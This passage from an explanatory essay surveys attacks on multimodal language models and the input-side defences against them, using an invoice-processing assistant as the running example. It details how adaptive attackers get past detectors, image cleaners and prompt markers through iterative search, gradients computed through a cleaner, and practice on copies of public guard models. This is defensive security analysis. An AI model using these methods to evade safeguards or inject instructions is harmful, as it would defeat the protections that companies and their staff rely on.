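In the first four cases, someone tried to mislead a model. Only the phishing pages used images, and the detector they targeted wasn't a multimodal language model. None of the four used audio. The evidence that a black-box attacker can do harm through an image therefore comes mainly from experiments such as Repeat-After-Me, with little from recorded incidents.

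That record is also a biased sample. A provider can report only what happens on its own service, so OpenAI can't see an attack on a model that a company downloaded and runs itself. It doesn't see everything on its own service either. Its investigation of the Cambodian network, for example, began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some attackers use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. If our supplier alters a scan and the assistant reads 1,900 as 7,900, the accounts staff will probably assume it was a reading error and won't report an attack.

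Someone who accepts the fourth premise can fairly reply that the bias also hides ordinary injections, and that defenders have to base their plans on something. The known cases do show that simple access is often enough, but we can't tell from them what share of all attacks begin that way.

### Counting papers

In most of the research literature, the attacker has black-box access, but this may not settle whether such access is the main practical threat. In Jain and colleagues' survey, 36 of the 65 works (55%) are black-box, and the share rises to 69% if every study that spans several access levels includes a black-box test.

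These counts show what researchers chose to study, and a paper may describe a method that thousands of people use or one that nobody has tried outside a laboratory. Researchers also have a reason to favour black-box studies, because they can test the best-known commercial models only that way. Jain and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, and 20 of the 65 came from their discussion of threat models and vulnerabilities rather than from their main classification of attacks. Because transfer counts as black-box, some of the 36 may describe attackers who compute gradients on a surrogate.

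Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that the threats academics study don't always match how companies use AI. Academics often test a model alone, for instance, when in practice it is one part of a longer pipeline. The rest of the pipeline mattered in EchoLeak. Without the software that fetched the image, the data would have stayed in Copilot's answer unless the employee clicked a link.

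### Open weights and shared parts

Many companies can avoid sending documents to an outside provider by running an open-weight model, so white-box access to the model is not unusual. But an attacker who only wants the assistant to act has little to gain from gradients. Chen and colleagues' readable line worked in over 82% of cases on open-weight models such as Qwen3.6-27B without using the weights.

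An attacker who wants to stay hidden has more to gain from access to the model's weights. On Claude and GPT-5.5, the readable line of text stopped working once the researchers faded it into the page, but white-box attackers have controlled open models through changes that most people would miss. The weights could therefore be very useful to a supplier trying to hide an attack in invoices that a clerk will see.

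Attackers may also know part of a closed system if it shares an encoder or other parts with public models. This knowledge has helped little in forcing the leading commercial models to take an exact action, though it may be enough to make one misread a total.

### Rare attacks that affect everyone

Even if black-box attacks are the most frequent, they may not be the most harmful. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, and the argument's conclusion covers only likelihood.

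Suppose that injected invoices cost the company €10,000 once a year on average. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that someone exploits a backdoor in the assistant's image encoder and takes €5 million before anyone notices. Each attack then has an expected loss of €10,000 a year. But if 1,000 companies use the same encoder, the backdoor could hit all of them at once, while injected invoices arrive one at a time.

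These figures are invented, and the 1 in 500 is the hardest to replace with a real one, because an untriggered backdoor leaves nothing to report. A defender can't treat that lack of reports as evidence of zero risk, but a severe, uncertain threat doesn't automatically come first either. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers prefer the cheapest route to their goal, and that a defence which stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable because they are more common. The sensible order depends on what each defence costs and how much loss it prevents. Money spent on checking invoices may prevent none of the loss from a backdoored encoder.

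### The claim that survives

Black-box access is the main practical threat for a company that uses a closed model through an API, lets it read email, documents or web pages from outsiders, and connects it to private data or tools. That company should plan first for attackers who know nothing about the model's internals, including those who can't query its system and can only place content where the system will read it, as in EchoLeak.

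If the invoice assistant runs on a rented closed model, the company should therefore address readable instructions in invoices and jailbreaks by its own staff before calculated pixel changes. If the assistant runs on weights that anyone can download, calculated pixel changes should also be a high priority, especially if the company relies on a clerk to catch anything odd. A firm that publishes an encoder for others to build on should not put the black-box attacker first, because one person who tampers with the release could reach every system that uses it.

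## What an input-side defence does, and when it covers an attack

A company that rents a closed model can't retrain it, but it can add an input-side defence against printed instructions, jailbreaks or altered pixels.

The whole model is F(x, q) = L(C(E(x)), q). The defence is a function g that receives the image and the request first. It may pass them on unchanged, alter them before passing them on, or block them. The system under attack is then F(g(x, q)), or F(g(x)) for short. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing attacks against defences, uses nearly the same formula. The defence doesn't change F's weights or internal calculations, so a company can put the same g in front of different models.

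An image that fools the model F may no longer do so after the defence g alters it. But g may also turn an input that F would have refused into one that F answers.

Most input-side defences detect and block bad inputs, clean the signal, turn images into text, or rewrite or add to the prompt. Some combine several of these.

### Detecting and blocking

A detector scores each input and blocks those above a threshold. Many detectors are guard models, such as Llama Guard 4, which developers train to label inputs safe or unsafe. Others measure some property of the input. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIDER, an early detector of this sort, for images that an attacker has calculated with gradients.

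CIDER relies on a side effect of the attack. An image calculated to help a harmful request succeed tends to have feature vectors closer to the text of that request than an ordinary photograph does. This closeness varies so much between requests that no single cut-off separates attack images from clean ones. CIDER therefore measures how far the closeness drops when a denoiser smooths the image. It runs the denoiser for 350 steps, checks after every 50, and blocks the input if at any check

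⟨E_text, E_original⟩ − ⟨E_text, E_denoised⟩ > τ

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.22, the drop is 0.08, and CIDER blocks the image if τ is less than 0.08.

The researchers set the threshold τ so that 95% of clean images passed. At that setting, CIDER caught about 80% of attack images. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. The check added only about a second per input, but the protected models scored about 30% lower on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image understanding.

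That loss is much larger than would be expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. One likely reason is that the researchers chose τ using clean photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests. Ordinary questions are usually about the picture, so smoothing away what the user asked about may also lower the similarity.

Xu and colleagues also tried letting the model answer from the denoised image instead of blocking it. This barely reduced performance on ordinary inputs, but it removed much of the protection.

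### Cleaning the signal

A cleaner doesn't decide whether an image is malicious. It alters every image, aiming to destroy any calculated pattern and keep what a person would notice. JPEG compression does this cheaply by discarding fine detail. A diffusion cleaner first adds random noise in many small steps:

x_s = √α_s · x_{s−1} + √(1 − α_s) · ε

In this formula, x_s is the image after step s, ε is random noise, and α_s sets how much noise the step adds. With α_s = 0.99, a step keeps 99.5% of each pixel value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A neural network trained on ordinary images then removes the noise step by step. The added noise masks the attacker's faint pattern, and the network fills in what a natural image would probably have contained.

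How well cleaning an image works depends on the attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested attack images that were prepared on an encoder and then used against other models. On average, these images succeeded 43% of the time with no defence, 29% after JPEG compression and 26% after DiffPure, a widely used method that cleans images with a diffusion model. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested DiffPure on attack images calculated with full access to four open models. These succeeded 86% to 90% of the time without a defence and never after cleaning. They had to force particular text into the answer, so even a small disturbance may have been enough to make them fail.

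In the same experiments, cleaning images with DiffPure also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Across thirteen tests of ordinary use, LLaVA kept 89% of its performance, but the other three models kept only 67% to 70%. The losses were largest on documents, charts and web pages, because DiffPure erases fine text. This is a serious problem for our invoice assistant. If DiffPure redraws a faint 1 as a 7, the assistant will report the wrong total even though nobody attacked it.

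### Turning images into text

Because safety training covers text best, some defences describe the image in words and have the model judge those instead. Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, built a recent pipeline of this kind, which works as follows:

1. DefenSee compares the input with small sets of known malicious and harmless examples. It goes further only if the input resembles a malicious example or is unlike all the harmless ones.
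2. It makes two altered versions of the image. One highlights the regions that most and least affect a vision model, and the other removes the background. A separate model reads any text in the image.
3. GPT-4o describes the altered versions in words.
4. DefenSee puts the descriptions, the text from the image and the user's request into a prompt. The prompt tells the protected model to refuse if the request could lead to harm, and otherwise to answer it.

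DefenSee lowered the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 47% to 1.4% on MiniGPT-4 and from 41% to 0.1% on a LLaVA model. The benchmark has 1,680 harmful requests, each in three image formats. Average processing time rose from 5.2 to 6.7 seconds. DefenSee also refused 12% of harmless MM-Vet questions on MiniGPT-4 and 14% on LLaVA.

The low success rates partly reflect how the test works. A third of the requests concern legal, financial or health advice or government decisions, and many assistants would reasonably answer some of these. Half of each score comes from a check that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. A defence that refuses readily will therefore do well. The tests also covered only harmful scenes and words in images, and Wang and colleagues left calculated pixel changes to future work.

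### Rewriting or adding to the prompt

A defence can also change the request q by paraphrasing it, adding a safety reminder, or putting markers around outside text and telling the model to treat that text as data.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains why these methods suit different attacks. Paraphrasing breaks up strings of optimised tokens but leaves a harmful request in plain language largely intact. Markers work only when the untrusted data is in a separate block. They can mark off text from a supplier's invoice, but not an employee's jailbreak, because the request itself is the attack.

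How well a reminder works depends on how well the model follows it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one added instruction protected LLaVA-1.6 almost completely in privacy tests, while Idefics2 still had privacy failures. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested a defence that adds benign content only when an input seems risky. It cut FigStep's success rate on a small Qwen3-VL model from 28% to 10.5%, while the model's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 59.2 to 58.9.

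*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines prompt changes with signal cleaning. DiffPure cleans the image. GPT-4o or a smaller Llama model rewrites the request in more detail without changing its meaning, which often makes a harmful purpose easier for the protected model to detect. GPT-2, an old and small language model, then adds a short suffix. The researchers trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the protected model's answer was harmless, 0 when it was harmful, and a penalty for drifting too far from GPT-2's original behaviour.

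These are the attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Attack | What it alters | No defence | Image cleaning only | Safety prompt only | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | Image | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ImgJP | Image | 75.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| GCG | Text | 60.0% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 80.0% | 80.0% | 27.0% | 0% |
| BAP | Both | 61.0% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 4.7% |

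The BAP result may overstate how well BlueSuffix works, because the researchers trained GPT-2 on BAP attacks covering the same topics as the test. On a different set of requests, BlueSuffix cut BAP's success rate from 80% to 7% on LLaVA and from 82% to 15% on MiniGPT-4. Harmful requests with no attack added still succeeded 17% of the time on MiniGPT-4, down from 29% without the defence.

When Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately, the rewriter and the suffix together protected better than the rewriter and the image cleaner. The rewriter sometimes made a jailbreak stronger when used without the suffix, so a defence can help an attacker.

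BlueSuffix seemed to reduce performance only slightly in ordinary use. The share of harmless requests that LLaVA answered properly fell from 81.6% to 78.0%. However, those 500 requests came from a text-only collection, and the researchers paired each with a harmless image, so the model could probably answer most of them without using the image. Given DiffPure's losses on documents in the AVERT experiments, BlueSuffix would probably reduce performance much more on a task such as reading invoices.

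### The same attacks against different defences

Teams that build defences usually choose the attacks they test them on. Jia and colleagues instead ran 13 defences against the same four attacks on GPT-4o. They classed ten of the defences as acting on inputs, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, did what the request asked, and gave a fair amount of detail.

They used the text-in-image attack FigStep and three others. CS-DJ distracts the model with a collage of pictures, MML disguises the request and has the model decode it, and HIMRD splits the request between image and text. The table shows attack success rates for five of the ten defences.

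| Attack | No defence | AdaShield | UniGuard | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 | QGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | 23.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 21.6% | 18.7% |
| FigStep | 9.7% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| MML | 56.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 0.1% |
| HIMRD | 12.9% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

No defence worked best against all four attacks. AdaShield, a written safety prompt, did best against FigStep but let through most MML attacks. CIDER sharply reduced CS-DJ's success rate but barely affected the others. Its weak effect on FigStep and MML is unsurprising, because they don't use the calculated pixel changes CIDER was designed to find.

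Jia and colleagues conclude that input-side defences handle explicit triggers well but are less reliable when an attack spreads its meaning across the input. QGuard, a guard model, is an exception, since it stopped nearly every MML attack. However, the comparison covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests each defence would block. A filter that rejected every request containing a puzzle might do equally well against MML while also blocking harmless puzzles.

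### Border cases

Researchers disagree on where the input side ends. ECSO lets the model answer, then prompts the same model to check whether its answer is harmful. If it is, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again. JailGuard sends the model many altered copies of an input and treats widely differing answers as a sign of attack. Jia and colleagues class both defences as input processing, but *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) classes them as output validation. The second classification fits F(g(x)) better, because both defences need the model's answers before they can act.

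Filters that check only the finished answer are not input-side defences, but they can catch an attack whose disguise got it past the input check, because the harmful content may be plain in the answer. In the GPT-4o tests, an output filter called MLLM-Protector cut MML's success rate from 57% to 0.3%, although another, ShieldLM, only cut it to 56%.

*AVERT* describes a defence of the same name that works inside the model. After the model answers, AVERT compares the model's internal activations with those for clean images and finds the directions in which they differ most. It then tests whether the answer becomes much less likely without those directions, or stays likely when the user's question is replaced with an unrelated one. If either is true, the model answers again with those directions removed from its image data.

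AVERT cut average attack success to at most 0.6% on the four open models and kept at least 96% of their ordinary performance. It changes how F computes its answer, so it isn't an input-side defence. A company that rents a closed model can't use it.

Some systems have components both before and after the model. In *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), a component called Shield sits before the model and blocks a request, reframes it or forwards it with guidance. Other components check the answer and prompt for a new one if necessary. Shield on its own is an input-side defence, but the whole system is not.

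Shield alone cut attack success from 68% to 54% on LLaVA-1.5 but raised it from 6% to 26% on Llama 3.2 Vision. The Llama model failed to follow 73% of the requests without Shield and 39% with it. Shield's guidance seems to have helped the model interpret requests, including harmful ones.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called Pictionary, which converts documents and tool outputs into images of black text on a white background. The user's request and the system prompt stay as text. Pictionary is an input-side defence because it changes only the form in which the model receives the data.

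Pictionary works because models are less likely to follow instructions in images than instructions in text. When the researchers gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text. On a test with instructions hidden in documents, Pictionary cut attack success from 75% to 0% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 98% to 55% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

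The defence lowered scores on customer-service tasks by at most about two percentage points. On programming tasks, however, scores fell by 9 and 10 points for two of the three models tested, because one misread character can ruin a code edit. A task that depends on an account number can fail for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues exclude image attacks from Pictionary's scope. In our example, Pictionary could protect the assistant from instructions on the supplier's web pages or in text extracted from a PDF. It would not protect against an instruction printed on a photographed invoice, because that instruction is already in an image.

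Pictionary and DefenSee convert data in opposite directions, and both can help because they address different attacks. Models are often worse at refusing harmful requests in images than in text, so converting images to text helps against the employee's jailbreak. But models are also less likely to follow instructions in images, so converting the supplier's invoice to text could make the model more likely to follow a payment instruction hidden in it.

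### Four conditions for covering an attack

An input-side defence covers an attack when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The harmful material passes through g.
2. g examines what the model will receive.
3. g can recognise the harm from that input.
4. g withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

An input-side defence can cover an attack only if the attack material passes through g. In the BlueSuffix results, cleaning only the image left AutoDAN's success rate at 80%, because that attack is entirely in the text. A backdoor in the encoder doesn't pass through g either. A defence can also miss an attack because the input doesn't trigger the defence. ECSO, for example, runs its caption check only when the input includes an image. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested harmful requests typed in encoded form. Adding an unrelated image cut their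 success rate by up to 73 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, probably because it triggered ECSO's check.

The second condition concerns the software between g and the model. If g reads the text layer of a PDF but the model receives pictures of the pages, g has checked a different version of the document. The same can happen if the company's software resizes an image after g has checked it.

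Recognising the harm means telling it apart from legitimate content. A cleaner does this without an explicit decision, by removing the harmful part and keeping the useful part. Calculated pixel noise differs from print, so a cleaner has some chance of removing the noise and keeping the print. An instruction at the foot of an invoice is printed in the same way as the total, so a cleaner that preserves the total will probably preserve the instruction too. A guard model that reads the page has a better chance, because a legitimate invoice is unlikely to contain instructions to software. If the only harmful content is a wrong bank account number, g can't recognise the fraud without the supplier's real details.

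The fourth condition matters because most of the attacks in these tests were designed without considering the defence in front of the model. Someone who knows about g can look for inputs that make F(g(x)) fail, so a low success rate for older attacks isn't enough to show that g will withstand a new one.

### What false alarms cost

A detector that catches most attacks can still be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a company processes 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious images and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 950 malicious images and 9,990 harmless ones.

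| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged images are malicious. In general, if a share p of images is malicious, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the malicious share of flagged images is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

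The result depends heavily on p, which the company usually doesn't know. If only 10 of the million images were malicious, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and still flag about 10,000 harmless ones. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged images to be malicious. A detector with DefenSee's 12% false-refusal rate on MiniGPT-4 would flag about 120,000 harmless images, although the MM-Vet questions behind that rate may be harder to judge than routine invoices.

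Blocking any input that at least one of several detectors flags would catch more attacks, but it would also block more harmless inputs. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless images could together wrongly flag up to 2%.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on what the company does with flagged invoices. If it rejects them all, 9,990 harmless ones go unpaid until someone sorts them out. If a flag only stops the assistant from starting a payment by itself, a clerk has to look at all 10,940 flagged invoices. At one minute each, that takes about 182 hours per million invoices processed.

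## How protection changes when the attacker knows the defence

Whether an input-side defence withstands an adaptive attack depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. Many definitions of the usual access labels, such as those of Li and colleagues, describe access to the model rather than knowledge of the defence. An attacker can have every weight of the model F and know nothing about the defence g in front of it, or know g in full without having any of F's weights.

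| Access to the defence | What the attacker can do | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of it | Prepare an attack on F alone, which may or may not survive g | A supplier who doesn't know that the company cleans its images |
| Can query the defended system | Try inputs, see what F(g(x)) returns and keep what works | The employee |
| Holds a copy of the defence | Test inputs privately until one passes g, then send only that one | A supplier who learns that the company uses a public guard model |
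| Holds the defence and the model | Calculate an input that works on F(g(x)) as a whole | A supplier who also knows which open-weight model the company runs |

An attacker with a copy of the defence g can make thousands of failed attempts to get past it without any of them appearing in the company's logs. An input that passes g must still work on the model F.

Some papers use one label to cover an attacker's access to both the model and the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of image cleaning for agents, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has white-box access to the agent's model but doesn't know its defence.

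### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to defences for language models. They assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence doesn't pass a test only because the attacker was weak.

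One argument for assuming that the attacker knows the defence is that designs leak and are hard to replace. A company can change a stolen key in minutes, but most input-side defences have no key. If the protection depends on keeping secret that the company halves image resolution, one employee can end it by disclosing this. Many components are public anyway, including the weights of several guard models and the code for DiffPure.

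The argument against testing with an attacker who knows the defence is that many real attackers don't know it and won't spend weeks studying it. A company that tests only against the best-informed attacker might throw out a cheap filter that would stop most of the attacks it receives. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this, and say detectors are useful, though limited, because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

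Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. A company deciding whether to claim that a defence covers an attack should assume that the attacker knows the defence. Results against unaware attackers are more relevant for estimating how many of next month's attacks the defence will stop, as long as the attackers stay unaware.

Keeping a defence secret may also protect less than it seems to. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model tries to make the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injected instruction. The attacker isn't supposed to know about the second run. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a standard injection got past MELON 23% of the time. An automated search that tried injections and observed the results removed most of the protection,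 raising the rate to 76% without using any knowledge of MELON. With full knowledge of the design, the rate rose to 95%.

### Twelve text defences under adaptive attack

MELON was one of twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Of the other eleven, three add instructions or markers to the prompt, four are detectors, and three retrain the model. The last, Data Sentinel, checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. Eight of the twelve are input-side defences. The exceptions are MELON, which needs to see the model's tool calls, and the three that retrain the model.

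Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

The attacker had up to 800 queries per scenario in the tests on agents. One language model generated new wordings based on the results of earlier ones, and another scored each result from 1 to 10. In tests against detectors, the attacker also saw the confidence score, which an ordinary customer usually wouldn't. To test several other defences, the team trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. It also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

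The table shows results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads outside text. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
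| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (markers) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so testing with that attack alone would have given even the undefended model a perfect score. Successful searches on Gemini were short, with medians between 13 and 46 queries. On Gemini, the adaptive attack beat Model Armor, a Google product whose design isn't public, as often as it beat Protect AI, which anyone can download, but Model Armor held up clearly better on GPT-5 Mini.

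Some defences still helped against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to below 50%, which is too large a drop to be chance. Nasr and colleagues expect attackers with a bigger budget to eliminate such differences, but they didn't test this. But Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it, and a detector tuned to raise fewer false alarms might not resist attacks as well.

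Human participants did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The participants did this with only the second kind of access in the earlier table, and without knowing which defences, if any, were in place.

A newer text defence held up better, although against weaker attackers. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that reduces a request to a structured summary, rebuilds the request from that summary alone, and looks for anything important that was lost. A second check judges the original request directly. The attacker can query the defended system but sees no part of an answer until both checks finish. Three automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. The 10% result was for PAIR, whose prompts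 had succeeded about 5% of the time when prepared in advance. All three were existing general-purpose attacks, so nobody has yet shown what an attack built specifically for DoubtProbe would achieve.

### From text to images

Neither study tested images. Their results apply most directly when a company extracts an invoice's text and passes it to a text detector, because the supplier then faces the same kind of detector that Nasr and colleagues defeated. The search method also carries over to images, since Repeat-After-Me refines a printed line with much the same loop.

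Whether images help or hurt the defender may depend on whether the attacker has the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues note that simple gradient methods have reliably broken defences for image classifiers, whereas gradient attacks on text remain slow and unreliable. An image defence in front of an open-weight model may therefore be easier to break than a text defence. If the model is closed, the attacker mostly has to rely on readable text in the image, which a person might notice.

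The best evidence on defences against readable text in images comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested seven simple defences on three commercial models. Each figure is the percentage of 100 cases in which the image still made the model issue the exact tool call the attacker wanted.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
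| Instruction to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Chen and colleagues optimised every image against the unprotected model and then added the defence, so the table covers only attackers who don't know about the defence. The 4% for GPT-5.5 is especially fragile. Without a defence, very small print succeeded only 5% of the time on that model, while print twice as tall succeeded 43% of the time. Halving the resolution probably works by making the line hard to read, so an attacker who knew about it could try to keep the line legible.

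Marking the extracted text as untrusted gave the most consistent protection. It did better than removing suspected injections, perhaps because the model received the original image in both cases and could still read the removed line there. An attacker who could query the defended system would look for wording that the model obeys despite the marks. Spotlighting also relies on marks, and an adaptive search beat it 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That test used an older model reading text, so it suggests that the 5% and 6% in the table could rise under an adaptive attack, but it doesn't show by how much.

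### Calculating through a cleaner

An attacker who holds both the cleaner and the model can include the cleaner in the calculation. Instead of minimising −log p(t | x + δ, q), they minimise

−log p(t | g(x + δ), q)

Each step then accounts for how g will change the image. If g adds random noise, the attacker averages the loss over several random draws. If part of g, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, has no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

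PRAC, an earlier study cited by Lin and colleagues, tested JPEG compression as a defence for an agent built on Qwen3-VL. Compression cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attackers included the compression in their calculations, the rate rose to 53.3%. Compression still helped, but the adaptive attack reversed nearly half of the original reduction.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact compression setting. Lin and colleagues used photographs containing text, along with attack images prepared to survive a range of JPEG qualities. When the defence compressed images to JPEG quality 20, the model kept 70.6% accuracy against images prepared mainly for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding an image prepared for qualities of 10 to 95 lowered this to 58.5%. A supplier who guesses that the company compresses uploads can prepare for most of the likely settings at once.

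Diffusion cleaning did much better against attackers who hadn't prepared for it. On 60 pages from a simulated web shop, where the attacker could visibly alter one product photo, the agent chose the right product 85% of the time with a diffusion cleaner. It did so at most 40% of the time with compression, added noise or coarser colours, each set to reduce accuracy on clean pages no more than the diffusion cleaner did. Lin and colleagues treat accuracy under an adaptive attack as an upper bound on a cleaner's robustness, because a better attack could lower it. The 85% is even weaker evidence of robustness, because those attackers knew nothing about the cleaner.

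*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that better-informed attackers have broken diffusion-based image defences by backpropagating gradients through the whole denoising process, one segment at a time to save memory. Lin and colleagues also cite PureProof, a newer attack on multimodal models protected by DiffPure. According to the survey, nobody has published an adaptive attack that breaks CoDefend, another defence for multimodal models, but this may only mean that few people have tried.

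A mathematical guarantee would remove the need to guess what attackers know. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, prove one for the noise that a diffusion cleaner adds. Suppose a model sorts pictures into a fixed list of labels. With noise of standard deviation σ added to the clean picture, it picks the right label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂. An attacker's change δ then can't alter the most likely label if

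σ ≥ 2‖δ‖₂ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

However, the formula requires a lot of noise. If the attacker changes every value in a 224 × 224 image by 8/255, ‖δ‖₂ is about 12.2. Even with p₁ at 99.9% and p₂ at 0.1%, σ has to be at least 3.9, nearly four times the full range from black to white. No model is likely to recognise such a noisy image 99.9% of the time, so the guarantee is useful only for much smaller changes. The guarantee also applies only to choosing among labels, whereas the invoice assistant writes free text and calls tools.

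### Three hundred attempts

A defence without a guarantee lets some attempts through, and attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the defence, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if the chance per attempt is a small p, the attacker needs about 3/p attempts to reach 95%. Improving the defence tenfold, to p = 0.1%, raises the number to about 3,000. That would stop someone who types each attempt by hand, but a script could make 3,000 attempts in a day.

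In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode when MELON protected it, compared with 11.1% without MELON. The low rate can mislead, because 300 independent attempts at 0.4% would still give an attacker a 70% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the system always gives the same answer to the same image, sending that image 300 times is no better than sending it once. An average success rate of 1% can also hide large differences between cases. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on one document in ten and never on the rest, the average is 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen document give only about a 10% chance of at least one success.

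In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a single attempt caused the tool call in 6% of cases on GPT-5.5. If attempts had been independent with that chance of success, at least one of 100 would have succeeded in almost every case. The search made up to 1,600 attempts per case and learned from the failures, yet it succeeded in only 47% of cases. Some cases were probably much harder than others. A calculation that assumes independence can also underestimate an attacker, because each failure can help improve the next attempt.

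A rate limit changes how long an attack takes. At ten attempts a day, 300 attempts take a month, which may give someone time to notice. An account ban changes how many attempts the attacker gets. If each failed attempt carries a chance b of a ban, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p = 1% and b = 5%, this is about 17%, compared with 95% before. Using ten accounts raises it to 84%. A ban works well against the employee, who has one identity and a job to lose, but poorly against anyone who can easily open more accounts. It also does nothing about attempts that come from different people. If 300 dishonest suppliers each send one invoice, no single account looks suspicious.

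Bans and rate limits can't stop attackers from practising on their own copy of the defence. A company can prevent this by writing its own detector and keeping it private. That is a good reason for some secrecy, even if the company follows Kerckhoffs's principle in testing and assumes that attackers know how the defence works.

### What theory rules out

Two groups of researchers have proved that filters, however well engineered, can't in general reduce p to zero, although their proofs depend on strong assumptions.

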